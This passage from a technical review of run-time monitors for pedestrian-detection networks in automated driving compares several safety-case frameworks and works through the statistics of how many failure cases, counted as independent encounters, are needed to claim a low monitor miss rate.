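| The scene | A trolley hides half of a person | Distance, occlusion, light and clutter |
| Sensor | The camera has low resolution | Sensitivity studies |
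| Labels | A labeller overlooks someone | Methods for comparing labellers |
| Model | The network hasn't learned to recognise crouching people | Confidence measures, such as dropout |
| Operation | The camera is out of alignment | Share of unfamiliar inputs while driving |

Run-time monitors are most relevant to the last two factors, but the others can distort a monitor's results. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on a test set and its monitor catches all of them. If labellers have also wrongly marked 20 correct outputs as errors and the monitor accepts them, it appears to have missed 20 of 120 errors, or 17%. An engineer who wants to show a miss rate below 1% therefore has to check the labels of apparent errors by hand.

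Czarnecki and Salay's position paper reports no tests. They leave to later work how each factor relates to the total uncertainty and how to structure the safety argument. Engineers can use their list of factors to find what a test has left out, but not to rank two monitors.

The frameworks therefore support different parts of a safety case:

| Framework | What it measures or limits | What its developers tried it on | Documented later use |
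|---|---|---|---|
| Henriksson and colleagues, 2019 | Detection of unfamiliar inputs, coverage | Small photographs, simulated roads | The group's own later studies |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Alarms, effect on the system, time and memory | Traffic signs, small photographs | Guerin and colleagues, who include Ferreira, cite it; Salvi and colleagues added a random monitor because of it |
| Czarnecki and Salay | Sources of uncertainty | Nothing | Henriksson and colleagues discuss it but find no quantitative treatment of model uncertainty |
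| Werling and colleagues | Injuries per hour for the whole car | BMW's Level 3 system | The same system's approval |
| Abbaspour and colleagues | Requirements for an AI component, remaining risk | An illustrative ODD monitor | None reported in the paper |

The BMW framework is the only one with a documented role in releasing a car, but its published examples use simplified numbers and omit the system's actual error rates. The benchmarks measure how monitors perform but don't link the results to injuries. An engineer could combine them by using the injury calculation to set a permitted miss rate and a benchmark-style test to check whether it is met.

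Henriksson also helped build SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a complete public safety case. The case includes an outlier detector and follows AMLAS, a guide to arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. SMIRK's images come from a driving simulator, so the case shows more about how to assemble the evidence than about how the detector would perform on the road.

### How many failure cases does a claim need?

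Suppose engineers want to claim that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of a network's errors. They need a sample of errors, because correct outputs provide no information about misses. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, engineers need enough cases to make this chance 5% or less:

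n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 1%, this gives 299 errors, and for p = 0.1% it gives 2,995. If the monitor misses any of them, engineers need a larger sample:

| Misses in the test | Errors needed for a miss rate below 1% | Errors needed for a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

Engineers have to fix the size of the test in advance. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the confidence is lower than 95%. They also have to test on errors they didn't use to choose the threshold.

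Many published tests are far too small to support such claims. Salvi and colleagues' test of fuzzy rules included only 13 hazardous misses, so even a monitor that caught all 13 could have a true miss rate of up to 21%. EvoEye raised an alarm before all 25 highway crashes in its test, but it could still miss up to 11% of similar crashes.

Collecting enough errors on the road can take years. In the pedestrian example, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the lane, so engineers would need about 30,000 encounters to collect 300 errors. At one encounter per 10,000 hours of driving, that would take 300 million hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than eight years. Engineers therefore have to stage or simulate most of the encounters, and then show that the resulting errors resemble those on the road.

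### Why 300 video frames are not 300 cases

The calculation assumes that the monitor misses each error independently of the others. This is wrong for consecutive video frames because they show nearly the same scene, so a monitor that misses an error in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

A common approximation for the number of independent cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames from each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. Suppose 300 error frames come from ten encounters with 30 frames each, and ρ is 0.9. They are then worth about 11 independent cases. Without any misses, these support a claim that the miss rate is below about 24%, compared with 1% for 300 independent cases.

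The Chalmers framework's 75,000 night images from real drives correspond to only ten five-minute videos, since each video has 7,500 frames at 25 frames a second. Even these videos may not be fully independent if they share a camera, a driver or a city.

A safer method is to count each encounter once, however many frames it lasts, and decide in advance what counts as a miss. Henriksson cites a proposed requirement that a detector must not miss an object in more than one of five frames. Engineers could similarly require a monitor to raise an alarm early enough for the fallback to work. If many encounters come from the same drive, engineers should also check whether the misses cluster in a few drives.

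### Failures that the sample leaves out

Testing more errors of one kind doesn't show whether the monitor catches errors of another kind. Suppose the monitor catches all 300 independent errors in a test with fog and rain, but 10% of the network's errors on the road involve people carrying large objects, which the test did not include. If the monitor misses all of those, its total miss rate is at least 10%, although the test result seemed to limit it to 1%.

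Engineers can reduce this risk by testing each known kind of failure separately. With ten kinds, showing that the miss rate for each is below 1% takes about 3,000 errors in total. If they want 95% confidence that all ten rates are below 1%, they need 528 errors of each kind, or 5,280 in total, by a cautious calculation. To estimate an overall miss rate, they also need to know how often each kind occurs in the operational design domain (ODD).

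No sample can cover a kind of failure that nobody has thought of or encountered. Czarnecki and Salay therefore call for extensive field tests to discover new situations, and Werling and colleagues continue to monitor cars after release. BMW's framework allows engineers to switch the function off temporarily on certain road sections if the system or its surroundings behave differently from the model.

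Retraining the network also changes the errors that the monitor has to catch. Engineers can reuse the recorded encounters, but they have to run the new network on them, identify its errors again and count how many the monitor misses. If the new network makes only 50 errors on the old recordings and the monitor catches them all, that result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6%.
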